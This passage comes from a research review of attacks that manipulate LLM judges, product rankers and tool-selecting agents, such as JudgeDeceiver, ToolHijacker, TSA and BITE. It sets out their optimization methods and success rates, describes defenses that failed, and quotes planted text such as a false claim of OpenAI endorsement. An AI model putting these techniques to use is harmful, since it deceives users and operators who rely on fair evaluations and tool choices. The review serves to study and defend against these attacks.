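*Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapted this search to LLM judges. Its attack, JudgeDeceiver, adds 20 tokens to a poor answer so that the judge prefers it to any competing answer. The attacker has the judge's weights and prompt, but hasn't seen the other answers and doesn't know where in the list the poor one will appear. The attacker therefore has GPT-3.5 write stand-in competitors, and the search tries the poor answer in every position.

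The loss has three weighted parts:

*L = α·L(verdict) + β·L(letter) + λ·L(perplexity)*

The first part of the loss falls as the judge becomes more likely to write the whole sentence that names the answer as the best. The second part falls as the judge becomes more likely to write the answer's option letter, the one token that decides the verdict. The third part is the perplexity of the added string, which discourages strings garbled enough for a filter to catch. At each step, the search sums the loss over all the positions the answer could take in the list. Once the string wins in every position against one set of competing answers, the search brings in another set.

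The first version of the paper, from March 2024, covered 20 questions, with the open models OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B as judges. JudgeDeceiver's answers won 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the judge and the question set. Answers with an ordinary sentence of praise added won roughly 10% to 20% of the time, and those with plain GCG strings 30% to 40%. The success of the plain GCG strings also depended heavily on the order in which the judge saw the answers. On one question set, Mistral-7B chose answers with these strings 38% of the time, but chose them in both orders only 8.6% of the time. JudgeDeceiver's answers won in both orders at least 79% of the time.

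Further tests on a single question show that the search doesn't reliably find the best string. Its string won 97% of the time when the search started from one word repeated 20 times, but only 70% when it started from 20 exclamation marks. Strings optimized on lists of four answers won at least 98% of the time on lists of two to four, but only 79% on lists of five. The search tailored each string to one answer to one question, so these rates don't apply to a text that must win on requests the writer has never seen.

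In the paper's final version, Shi and colleagues report that the method also worked in case studies on model-driven search, tool selection and AI feedback for training. The detection methods they tried were not enough to stop it. Because the method generates a new string for each question, the case studies are only weak evidence that these settings share a weakness.

### Product suffixes and the order of the list

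The same search can push a product up a ranking. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave the open model Llama-2 a catalog of ten invented coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. The wanted output *y* was the start of a numbered list with the target machine in first place. They inserted a row of asterisks in that machine's catalog entry and ran GCG on it.

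One target product cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it before the search. After 100 steps, it was the top recommendation. Another product cost $89 and usually came second. It took about 1,000 steps to reach first place and stay there. The catalog stayed in the same order throughout both searches.

The advantage shrank when Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the catalog. Over 200 trials, the string improved the $199 machine's rank in about 40% of cases and left it unchanged in about 60%. For the $89 machine, the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. The search had found strings suited to one arrangement of the prompt. Shuffling the catalog at every step of the search largely solved this problem, and the new strings helped both machines more often.

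A later test was less favorable to these suffixes. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the method on four newer or different open models and three kinds of product, shuffling the list in each trial. The promoted product's average rank was between 5.6 and 6.9 in all twelve combinations of model and product. With ten products and no added text, the average should be 5.5, so the suffixes never improved on that baseline. However, Xing and colleagues calculated the baseline rather than measuring it, and a ranker that left products out could push the average above 5.5, so the results don't show that the suffixes did harm.

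### Adding fluency to the objective

Gibberish in a product description is easy to notice, so some methods also optimize for fluency. *StealthRank* combines rank and fluency in a single quantity, called the energy, which is low for text that does well on both. It lowers the energy with Langevin dynamics, which follows the slope downhill but adds random noise at every step. The noise helps the search escape mediocre solutions where plain downhill steps would get stuck.

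Xing and colleagues' own method, Rank Anything First (RAF), builds its text from left to right. For each new token, it shortlists 512 candidates by combining the slope of the ranking loss with the token's probability as the next word. It then calculates the true ranking loss and the readability loss of each candidate, and gives readability the weight

*w = β · (Hmax − H) / Hmax*

where *H* is the entropy of the model's next-word prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and *Hmax* is the largest value it can take. After "stainless", the next word is almost certain to be "steel", so *H* is low and readability dominates. Where many words would fit, the weight falls and the search can take the one that helps the product most. The final choice is partly random, again to avoid getting stuck.

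In Xing and colleagues' tests, RAF brought the average rank to between 2.4 and 5.3. StealthRank's average ranged from 4.3 to 7.3 and was better than 5.5 in five of the twelve combinations. RAF's text also had the lowest perplexity, 11 to 29, compared with 26 to 240 for the Kumar and Lakkaraju suffixes.

Requiring fluency rules out most strings, and it made JudgeDeceiver slightly less effective. Without its perplexity term, success on the single test question rose from 97% to 98%. In the ranking tests, however, the most fluent method was also the most effective. A possible reason is that gibberish exploits quirks of one prompt, while a readable claim about a product means the same wherever the product appears in the list. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and RAF's own developers ran the ranking tests.

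### Edits proposed by a second model

Sellers rarely have the weights of the model that ranks their products. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, therefore adapted a jailbreak method that needs only the model's answers. They studied systems that read several product pages and reply with a written recommendation. A product's score depends on when the reply mentions it. With eight products, the first one mentioned gets 8 points, the last gets 1, and a missing product gets 0. The search tries to maximize the average score over replies, and it works like a growing tree:

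1. *Branch.* An attacking model reads the history of a planted text, including earlier versions, their scores and the ranker's replies. It reasons about what went wrong and writes several new versions.
2. *Evaluate.* The ranker answers the shopper's question twice with each version on the page, and the search averages the two scores.
3. *Prune.* Only the best versions survive to the next round. The search ends early if a version averages more than 7 of the 8 points.

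In each of 50 product categories, the researchers promoted the product that normally ranked lowest. On average, the planted text closed 58% of the gap to the top score with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 76% with Mixtral 8x22, 83% with GPT-4 Turbo and 96% with Llama 3 70B. Texts optimized for GPT-4 Turbo also closed 54% of the gap on a model from the search company Perplexity. That model read the texts from live web pages, where the researchers had repeated each one 15 times.

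In a separate experiment, Pfrommer and colleagues swapped the content of product pages and found that this hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo's rankings, which depended mainly on the product's name. Surprisingly, text planted on the same pages still changed the rankings a great deal. The researchers suggest that models trained to follow instructions respond to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears. If so, a page's ordinary content can have little effect on a ranker even when planted text on that page can easily manipulate it.

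ToolTweak, by Sneh and colleagues, uses a simpler loop without branches. In each of ten rounds, an attacking model reads all the competing tools, its own earlier names and descriptions, and the share of calls that each version received. It then proposes a new name and description. It is instructed to use subjective wording, slanted factual claims and implied comparisons with rivals, as long as the text stays plausible. ToolTweak selects the version with the highest share of calls.

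ToolTweak's average share of calls ranged from 34% with Llama 3.1 to 82% with DeepSeek. But one fixed passage used for every tool did better on five of the six models. With Grok 3 Mini, it won 90% of calls, compared with 51% for ToolTweak. The passage claimed that the tool was endorsed by OpenAI and had more than 100,000 users, and it urged the agent to call the tool whenever possible. ToolTweak was at a disadvantage because its text had to stay plausible, which ruled out such blatant lies. ToolTweak's figures are probably slightly too high, because each is the best of ten rounds on the same queries that guided the search.

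| Attack | What the search tries to raise | What the writer needs | Limits on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeDeceiver (Shi and colleagues) | Probability of a verdict naming the answer | Weights | 20 tokens, with a penalty for high perplexity |
| Product suffixes (Kumar and Lakkaraju) | Probability that the list starts with the product | Weights | One field of the catalog entry |
| *StealthRank* | Rank and fluency, combined in one energy | Weights | Fluency |
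| RAF (Xing and colleagues) | Probability of an output that names the product first | Weights | 30 tokens, each a likely next word |
| Tree search (Pfrommer and colleagues) | Average place in the written reply | The model's replies | Planted text in front of an unchanged page |
| ToolTweak (Sneh and colleagues) | Share of calls | Rival descriptions, sample queries and call counts | Plausible wording and unchanged inputs |

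The success rates of these attacks come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. However, *GEO-BENCH* compared such methods under one protocol.

### Getting retrieved, then chosen

In a large tool library, a description also has to get the tool onto the retriever's shortlist, and token search alone can do that. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues swapped tokens in a few passages to make them as similar as possible to a set of training queries. Retrievers then returned those passages for new queries too.

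ToolHijacker, the attack in Shi and colleagues' later paper on tool selection, targets both retrieval and the final choice of tool without access to the real agent. The attacker picks a task, such as weather forecasts, and has a language model write five stand-in requests. Each request comes with four stand-in tools, so the malicious tool competes in a list of five. The malicious tool's description has a part *R* for the retriever and a part *S* for the agent.

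The attack has a gradient-free version and a gradient-based version. In the gradient-free version, a language model writes *R* as a general description of a tool that would serve all five requests, and a tree search produces *S*. In each round of the search, an attacking model writes two variants of each surviving text, a stand-in agent picks a tool for every request, and the variants that won the most requests, up to ten, go on to the next round. The search stops as soon as one variant wins all five requests.

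In the gradient version, token swaps on *R* raise the average similarity between the description and the requests,

*(1/5) · Σ sim(f(qᵢ), f(R + S))*

where *f* gives a stand-in retriever's vector for a text and *q₁* to *q₅* are the requests. Token swaps on *S* then lower a loss much like JudgeDeceiver's, with the tool's name in place of the option letter.

Shi and colleagues tested the finished descriptions on two tool libraries, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each library, they used seven tasks with 100 new requests each. The gradient-free version used Llama 3.3 70B as the stand-in agent, and the gradient-based version used Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often each agent chose the malicious tool.

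| Agent's model | MetaTool, no gradients | MetaTool, gradients | ToolBench, no gradients | ToolBench, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.0% | 99.7% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.1% | 100% | 77.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.1% | 96.1% | 77.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 99.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.4% | 79.0% | 79.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
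| GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 91.6% | 78.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 91.9% | 85.1% | 84.4% |

MetaTool has four or five suitable tools for each task, so an agent picking at random among suitable tools would have chosen the malicious one about a fifth of the time. In ToolBench, a single planted description reached the shortlist of five for at least 95% of requests.

Attacks that weren't designed with the retriever in mind did much worse. With GPT-4o as the agent, five kinds of handwritten command succeeded at most 32% of the time, and JudgeDeceiver succeeded 27% to 28% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute the handwritten commands' low rates to the retriever, since a tool description made up of orders to the model has little in common with a question about, for example, the weather.

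They also tested the two parts separately, on one MetaTool task with GPT-4o. With *R* alone, the tool reached every shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it at most 5% of the time. With *S* alone, the version made without gradients put the tool on 65% of shortlists, and GPT-4o chose it for 63% of requests, or almost every time it was shortlisted. The gradient version of *S* put the tool on 99% of shortlists, but GPT-4o chose it for only 16% of requests. The search had optimized that string with *R* in front of it, which may explain why it worked poorly alone.

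The version without gradients also depended less on good stand-ins. It won 92% of the time after preparing with a single request, compared with 32% for the gradient version. Shi and colleagues tried eight stand-in agents against eight real ones, and the version without gradients never fell below a 70% success rate. The gradient version fell to 34% when Llama 2 7B stood in for Llama 3 70B. Token swaps seem to exploit details of one model, while edits by a language model produce sentences that other models process similarly.

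### Defenses that did not stop ToolHijacker

Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker against two defenses that retrain the model to ignore commands in the data it reads. StruQ puts the operator's prompt and the outside text in separate channels and trains the model to obey only the prompt. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that ignores a planted command over the one that obeys it. ToolHijacker still succeeded 93% to 99.7% of the time against StruQ and 87% to 97% against SecAlign.

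Known-answer detection puts an instruction to repeat a secret phrase before the suspect text, and flags the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the phrase. It detected none of the malicious descriptions, because the model repeated the phrase every time. Perplexity filters also missed most of the descriptions, though those rates are imprecise because there were only seven descriptions per library.

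Shi and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of obvious commands in their tool descriptions. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026) contradicts this. It reran ToolHijacker and obtained descriptions that openly ordered the model to always choose the tool. A language model prompted to look for attacks flagged 85% of these descriptions on one benchmark and 79% on another. The two teams may have started the search from different texts, which would affect the results. But if Shi and colleagues' descriptions also contained such orders, StruQ and SecAlign failed at exactly what their developers had trained them to do, which is worse than the failure Shi and colleagues describe.

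### Natural-sounding descriptions, optimized offline

*Spoofing the Toolbox* presents an attack, TSA, that searches for descriptions that get a malicious tool chosen without sounding like attacks. The malicious tool copies a specific legitimate one, and the agent must choose between them, with several unrelated tools also available. A small model, Qwen3 8B, writes ten versions of the legitimate tool's description and adds a direct recommendation to eight of them. A stand-in agent running on Llama 3.3 70B then picks a tool with each version in place.

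The agent can choose the malicious tool, the legitimate original, an unrelated tool or no tool, and the search bases its next edit on that choice. If the agent chose no tool, for example, the description has probably drifted too far from the task, so the search moves it back towards versions that worked. The editing model is also given examples of earlier successes and failures, each with its perplexity. It makes large changes after a run of failures and only small ones after a success. At the end, the attacker keeps the successful version with the lowest perplexity. The process takes about four and a half minutes per task and does not interact with the real agent.

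With ten tools available, TSA won 88% to 89% of requests on the stand-in model. It averaged 82% on four models not used in the search, including 90% to 92% on GPT-5 and 75% on the 2026 model Qwen3.8 27B. ToolHijacker averaged 68% on the same four.

These rates are less dramatic than they look, because an agent choosing at random between the copy and the original would pick the copy about half the time. An older attack that wraps the description in a tag marking it as important averaged 48%, so it may have had no effect. In a harder test, the malicious tool competed with three legitimate tools that could each do the job. An agent choosing at random would pick the malicious tool about 25% of the time, and with TSA it was picked 76% of the time.

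The descriptions also attracted little suspicion. Five detectors flagged at most about 6% of them. Twenty people ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). TSA's averaged 4.00 and the honest originals 4.03, while ToolHijacker's averaged 2.68. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference between TSA's descriptions and the originals, but participants clearly found ToolHijacker's more suspicious.

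The TSA description printed in the paper restates what the honest tool does and adds that the tool is reliable and precise. A person could have written it quickly. But descriptions rewritten by a fixed set of advertising rules won only 39% on the same four models, so the search does find wording that these models choose more often than general boasting.

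## Style, tone and preference for machine writing

Besides adding commands or invented credentials, a writer can leave the facts alone and change only the length, layout or tone, or have a language model rewrite the whole text. Researchers have tried this on chatbot answers, tool descriptions and job applications, and in each case it changed the scores or choices of judging models.

A judge may prefer rewritten text simply because it is better. A clear answer is more useful to a reader than a muddled one with the same facts, so a judge should score it higher. An experiment can therefore provide evidence of manipulation only if it holds quality fixed or measures it.

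An early list of styles came from research on model-driven search. When Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimization (GEO) in 2024, they tested several ways to rewrite a web page. Some changed only the wording, for example by making it more authoritative, simpler, smoother or more technical. Others added material such as statistics, quotations, citations or keywords. Like most later lists, this one mixes style with content.

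### Eight edits and 25 queries

Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, turned known biases of LLM judges into an attack called BITE, which chooses among eight edits to an answer. Five change the presentation by making the tone more cheerful, adding an emoji, adding redundant sentences, applying light formatting such as bold or italics, or converting the answer into labeled fields. The other three add a loosely related fact, a reference to a nonexistent book, or a note that most earlier evaluators gave the answer full marks. The researchers describe all eight as preserving the answer's meaning, but the book and the evaluators are invented, so those two edits are data injection rather than style.

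The attacker sees only the judge's score and can submit 25 versions of each answer. At every step, it has to choose between an edit that has worked so far and one it has hardly tried. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. BITE turns the question and the current answer into a vector *x*. For each edit *b*, it keeps a second vector *θ(b)* that predicts the gain in score, and it picks the edit with the highest value of

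*x·θ(b) + α·√(x·A(b)⁻¹·x)*

The first term is the predicted gain. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix *A(b)* records the situations in which BITE has already tried the edit, and the bonus shrinks as this record grows. The constant *α* sets how much the attack explores. Each round works like this:

1. Pick one of the three best versions of the answer so far at random.
2. Choose an edit with the formula and have a small language model apply it.
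3. Submit the result to the judge and record how much the score changed.
4. Update *θ(b)* and *A(b)* for that edit, and keep the three best versions.

The tests used questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, two of the benchmarks that the null model beat. Judges either scored a single answer from 1 to 9 or compared it with another answer. In comparisons, a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, except on Arena-Hard-Auto, where scores ranged from −2 to +2. The table shows the average gain on each judge, next to the best result from eight rival attacks. The rivals were planted commands, the null model and methods borrowed from jailbreaks.

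| Judge | Best rival attack | BITE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 1.29 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.49 | 1.73 |
| o3-mini | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.23 | 1.35 |

The comparison slightly favors BITE because, on Qwen3 and o3-mini, the best rival was a planted command that got one attempt per answer, while BITE got 25.

BITE also did well against JudgeDeceiver, the token search that needs the judge's weights. On three small judges, BITE gained between 1.5 and 2.0 points. After 600 steps, JudgeDeceiver had gained 1.0 point on one of them and 2.0 on another, slightly more than BITE. It gained nothing on the third, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. JudgeDeceiver pushes a judge towards an immediate verdict, which this kind of model doesn't give.

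The researchers also replaced parts of BITE with simpler procedures to find out which parts produced the gain. The next table shows average gains for answers scored from 1 to 9. "Objective" questions have a factual answer, while "subjective" ones are more open.

| Procedure | AlpacaEval, objective | AlpacaEval, subjective | Arena-Hard, objective | Arena-Hard, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity and fluency | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
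| Repeated rewrites of the same kind | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| Random choice among the eight edits | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| BITE | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

The bandit adds very little, since choosing edits at random gets at least 95% of the gain in every column. This isn't surprising, because the algorithm as written starts afresh for each question and can try each edit only about three times. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on what the bandit loses by not knowing the best edits in advance, but the limit grows with the length of the vector *x* multiplied by the number of edits, so it guarantees almost nothing after 25 rounds.

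Some of the gains in the last three rows are probably luck, since each row reports the highest of up to 25 scores. Luck should raise all three by a similar amount, though, so it doesn't explain why varied edits beat repeated polishing.

In a second test, on an automated peer-review benchmark, results depended much more on the judge. The average score rose from 5.67 to 7.63 with DeepSeek-R1 and from 5.28 to 7.44 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by less than half a point with each of the other three judges. The paper is unclear about which text BITE edited here. The main text presents the test as a way for authors to raise the scores of their submissions, while the appendix describes edits to a review.

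### Did the edits improve the answers?

A single rewrite for clarity, with none of the eight edits, raised the score about half as much as BITE did. Some of BITE's gain may therefore be a fair reward for an answer that reads better.

The rest is much harder to defend. Polishing an answer 25 times raised its score less than adding a random series of emojis, redundant sentences and irrelevant facts, which few readers would call an improvement. Yang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite every answer to remove stylistic elements before the judge saw it. On AlpacaEval, this lowered the average for BITE's answers from 8.55 to 6.67, close to the 6.35 of the unedited originals. On Arena-Hard-Auto, BITE's answers fell from 8.50 to 5.51, below the original 6.09. Rewriting the answers plainly therefore removed nearly all of the gain from the edits. The drawback for operators is that it also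 lowered the scores of honest answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, to 5.45.

The researchers' own check on content is weaker evidence. GPT-5 rated how well each edit preserved the meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. The redundant sentences and the labeled fields scored 1.00, and the invented book reference scored 0.72. Two answers can have the same meaning but differ in quality, however, and the study has no human ratings of whether the edits improved the answers.

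Style shouldn't affect whether an answer is correct, so the score gains on objective questions look like especially serious errors by the judges. However, the results don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and raising a correct answer's score from 6 to 8 is a much smaller problem than doing the same for a wrong answer.

### What different judges reward

Yang and colleagues used the data from all these attacks to estimate what each judge responds to. They measured 18 features of every edited answer, such as its length and its number of emojis, and fitted the equation

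*Δs = β₀ + β₁·Δf₁ + β₂·Δf₂ + … + ε*

where *Δs* is the change in score from the original answer, each *Δf* is the change in one feature and *ε* is what the equation leaves unexplained. A positive *β* means that scores tended to rise with that feature.

Nearly every judge gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics. The judges disagreed about other features, such as special characters. Scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 rose with the number of special characters, while those from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fell. These are correlations, and a single edit often changes several features at once, so another feature may explain the higher scores for answers with more italics.

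Answers that succeeded against one judge often failed against another. Answers optimized against Qwen3 did comparatively well on other judges, but answers optimized against other judges were less successful against Qwen3. DeepSeek-R1 was the easiest target. Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that developers have trained other models on text from influential ones such as Qwen3, and that this training passes on the influential models' preferences.

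The difference between the judges may be smaller than it looks. The researchers counted only attacks that had succeeded on the first judge, so the success rate on that judge is 100% by definition. If an answer's winning score was partly due to chance, the answer might also fail if the same judge scored it again. A fair comparison would require rescoring the answers with both judges.

Chatbot leaderboards already correct for style with a method called style control, which estimates how much of a score simple features such as length and headings can predict, and subtracts that amount. On AlpacaEval, BITE's answers scored 2.19 points more than the originals both before and after the correction. On Arena-Hard-Auto, their lead fell only from 2.41 to 2.19. A more flexible correction with all 18 features worked hardly any better.

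Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits something subtler than length and headings. This seems at odds with their finding that practically every judge rewards length. Another possible explanation is that the two calculations use different data. The analysis of each judge's preferences compares every edited answer with its own original, whereas the correction predicts raw scores across many questions. Differences between questions could easily hide the effect of style in the correction.

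### Praise for identical tools

Quality is easy to hold fixed with tools, because an experimenter can offer an agent the same tool twice with different descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, did this with 258 requests from a public benchmark. They paired each request with two copies of the right tool and edited the description of one. They ran every request in both orders, which was essential because, when the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

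The table shows how often the models correctly used the edited copy relative to the original. A value of 1 means no preference.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says that agents should call the tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claims to be the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Both of these together | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
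| Claims over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds an example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| More professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| More casual tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Several of these combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Changes to tone and length, the most purely stylistic edits, made little or no difference. The models responded to what the added sentences claimed or asked for. Advice to call the tool whenever possible is an instruction, so the strongest edits are partly instruction injection. But claiming that the tool is the most effective one also worked by itself.

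Faghih and colleagues then tested the edits on ten models. On average, the copy with both the instruction and the claim was used correctly in 82% of cases, against 7% for the original. The gap was most extreme for o4-mini, a reasoning model, which used the edited copy in 87% of cases and never used the original. More reasoning made GPT-5 mini much harder to fool with planted text in résumés, but the o4-mini result shows that reasoning doesn't help everywhere.

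Users lost nothing in these experiments, since both copies did the same job. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested what happens when the praised tool is worse, and also separated praise from information. Each listing had a shared description of what the tool does, neutral filler to even out the length, and optional additions. The possible additions were a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, and four kinds of praise: superlatives, popularity, endorsement by experts, and promises of happy users. A script made sure the praise contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool can do.

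Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, each had to pick one of two tools. All four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A checkable specification raised it by 28 and 40 points, about as much as a single superlative (31 and 39 points), so the models seem to give a checkable fact no more weight than an empty boast. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Wang added made-up statistics and endorsements to sales talk, which changed the pooled results by only 2 points.

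Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before running the main study, and held back three kinds of task for a final test. On those tasks, the combined praise still raised the share by 35 points with nano and 31 with mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to detect anything but large effects.

Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the required region or language, however much praise it got. But when a number in the tool's description was too small for the task, praise raised nano's choice of that tool from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case for nano was a tool with a 5 MB file limit and a request involving a 300 MB file. Nano chose that tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. This is direct evidence of manipulation, because the praise led the agent to a tool that would fail. However,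 Wang separated the two kinds of limit after seeing the data, so the difference between them needs a fresh test.

Warnings to the agent mostly failed. In exploratory tests on five models, Wang told the agent in its instructions that some tools were commercial partners. This lowered the heavily advertised tool's share by 12 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had practically no effect on the other four. Labeling the tool itself as sponsored worked better, lowering its share by 26 to 34 points on four models, but had no effect on DeepSeek-V3. A label next to the advertising claim may be harder to overlook than a general warning, and it also identifies the tool.

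Showing limits in separate fields instead of sentences helped nano, mainly by weakening the effect of the praise. When the weaker tool was praised, nano chose the capable one 49% of the time with the limits in prose and 75% with them in fields. Without praise, it did so 84% of the time with prose and 88% with fields, so it could already read the numbers in prose well when there was no praise beside them.

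Praise can be subtler than in these experiments. *MPMA*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to rewrite tool descriptions in one of four advertising styles: authoritative, emotional, exaggerated or subliminal. It then mutates and recombines the rewritten descriptions over several rounds, using GPT-4o to select the least suspicious versions. This selection doesn't take into account whether agents choose the tool.

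### The inputs a tool asks for

Along with a tool's description, an agent sees its server name, its tool name, and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, compared these four parts, changing one at a time. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting language models to tools. Tools that do the same thing can have very different schemas. The researchers counted 78 different sets of inputs among 169 records of a tool for sending email.

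They gave five models from 2026 a choice of two, three or five tools that could all carry out the request. To separate the effect of a change from the effect of list order, they modeled the probability that the agent picks the tool in position *i* as

*P(i) = exp(β·xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ + γⱼ)*

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the tool has one version of the changed part and 0 if it has the other, and *γᵢ* is the advantage of position *i*. A *β* of 1 multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen over an otherwise equal rival by about 2.7.

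Changes to the schema had the largest effect. With three tools to choose from, the median size of the clear effects was 3.82 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 46, compared with 1.48 for server names. Descriptions that explained the inputs helped in 21 of 30 combinations of model and task and never clearly hurt. Tool names rarely mattered. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, all five models picked the first one listed at least 92% of the time.

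ToolTweak had to leave the schema unchanged, so a vendor may be able to do more than attacks that rewrite only names and descriptions suggest. But a preference for one schema over another isn't necessarily a bias. Renaming the email tool's *to* field to *recipient_id* cut the tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it to *receiver* left the share at 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues think that *recipient_id* suggests an internal identifier, which an agent with only an email address can't supply. When they gave both fields the same explanation, the drop disappeared. And when a user asked to copy in a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second in the list.

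So the agents were partly judging whether each tool fit the request, which is what an operator wants. Their guess about *recipient_id* was reasonable but wrong, because both tools did the same job. Praise is different because it gives an agent no information to reason from.

### Résumés rewritten by the model that reads them

Many job applicants have a language model rewrite their text instead of picking edits one by one. If the employer screens applications with the same model, the model may prefer its own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) measured this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common, taken from a résumé-building site.

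The researchers removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. To keep length from deciding the comparison, they told the model to write between 32 and 84 words, the middle range of the human summaries. They then showed the same model only the original and new summaries, in random order, and asked it to pick the stronger one.

The five large models tested showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%, measured as the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human-written one. GPT-4o's score of 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%. Smaller models showed much less self-preference, with 28% for Mistral 7B and none for the smallest Llama model.

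Of all the studies of style, this one tries hardest to rule out the possibility that models choose machine text because it is better. The 67% to 82% range was calculated after adjusting for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. These measures only approximate quality, so Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B all consistently chose their own summary even where these readers preferred the human one. Better quality would not easily explain those choices. The evidence is thin, though, because each comparison had three readers and each reader judged 30 pairs.

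In another check, the models only improved the wording of the existing summary, as a real applicant might ask them to. The preference was weaker, but for some models the gap was still above 90% before the adjustment for quality.

Most of this effect may be a preference for machine writing in general rather than self-preference, since a model that favors all machine writing would also choose its own summary over a human one. The effect mostly disappeared when models compared their own summaries with another model's. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 still favored its own text over Llama 3.3 70B's by 15.5% and over GPT-4o's by 12%, but Llama showed little preference for its own text, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's text to its own. An applicant would apparently gain far more from using any capable model than from guessing which one the employer uses.

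To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, who each appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model shortlisted four of these ten entries. Xu and colleagues report that the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. Elsewhere they use "more likely" to mean a difference between two probabilities, so these figures may be percentage points. In a real pool, each summary would belong to a different person, and differences between the people would presumably matter more than the summary.

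Two remedies reduced the preference. Telling the model not to consider whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered it from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama. Taking a majority vote among the large model and two small ones lowered it to between 23% and 30%. The voting result is less impressive than it looks, because a majority vote would cut the gap in half even if the two small models chose at random. They would sometimes outvote the large model, but they would overturn its good judgments as often as its bad ones.

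### Which model wrote the cover letter

Even if every applicant uses a language model, the choice of model could matter. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates, with 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. To control for differences between candidates, the researchers compared each letter's score with the average for all eleven letters written for that candidate.

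The scoring models largely gave the same writers higher scores. When they were given only the letters, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, those by GPT-4o mini 0.44 above, and those by Llama 3.1 8B 0.53 below. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the writers was 0.63, where 1 means the same order. When the models were also given the candidates' CVs, the correlation fell to 0.27 and the largest average advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points.

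With the CVs included, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5-mini favored their own letters more noticeably, by 0.22 and 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. These effects are small, consistent with the weak preferences between models in the résumé study.

Small differences can still decide a close contest. Pagan and colleagues gave the stronger half of the candidates letters written by one model and the weaker half letters written by another, then counted how many weaker candidates moved into the top 25. About 8% did even when the same model wrote every letter, because the letters and the noise in the scores changed the order of candidates near the cutoff. The largest increase came when Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the strong candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote for the weak ones, which added 7.3 percentage points, or about two people out of 25.

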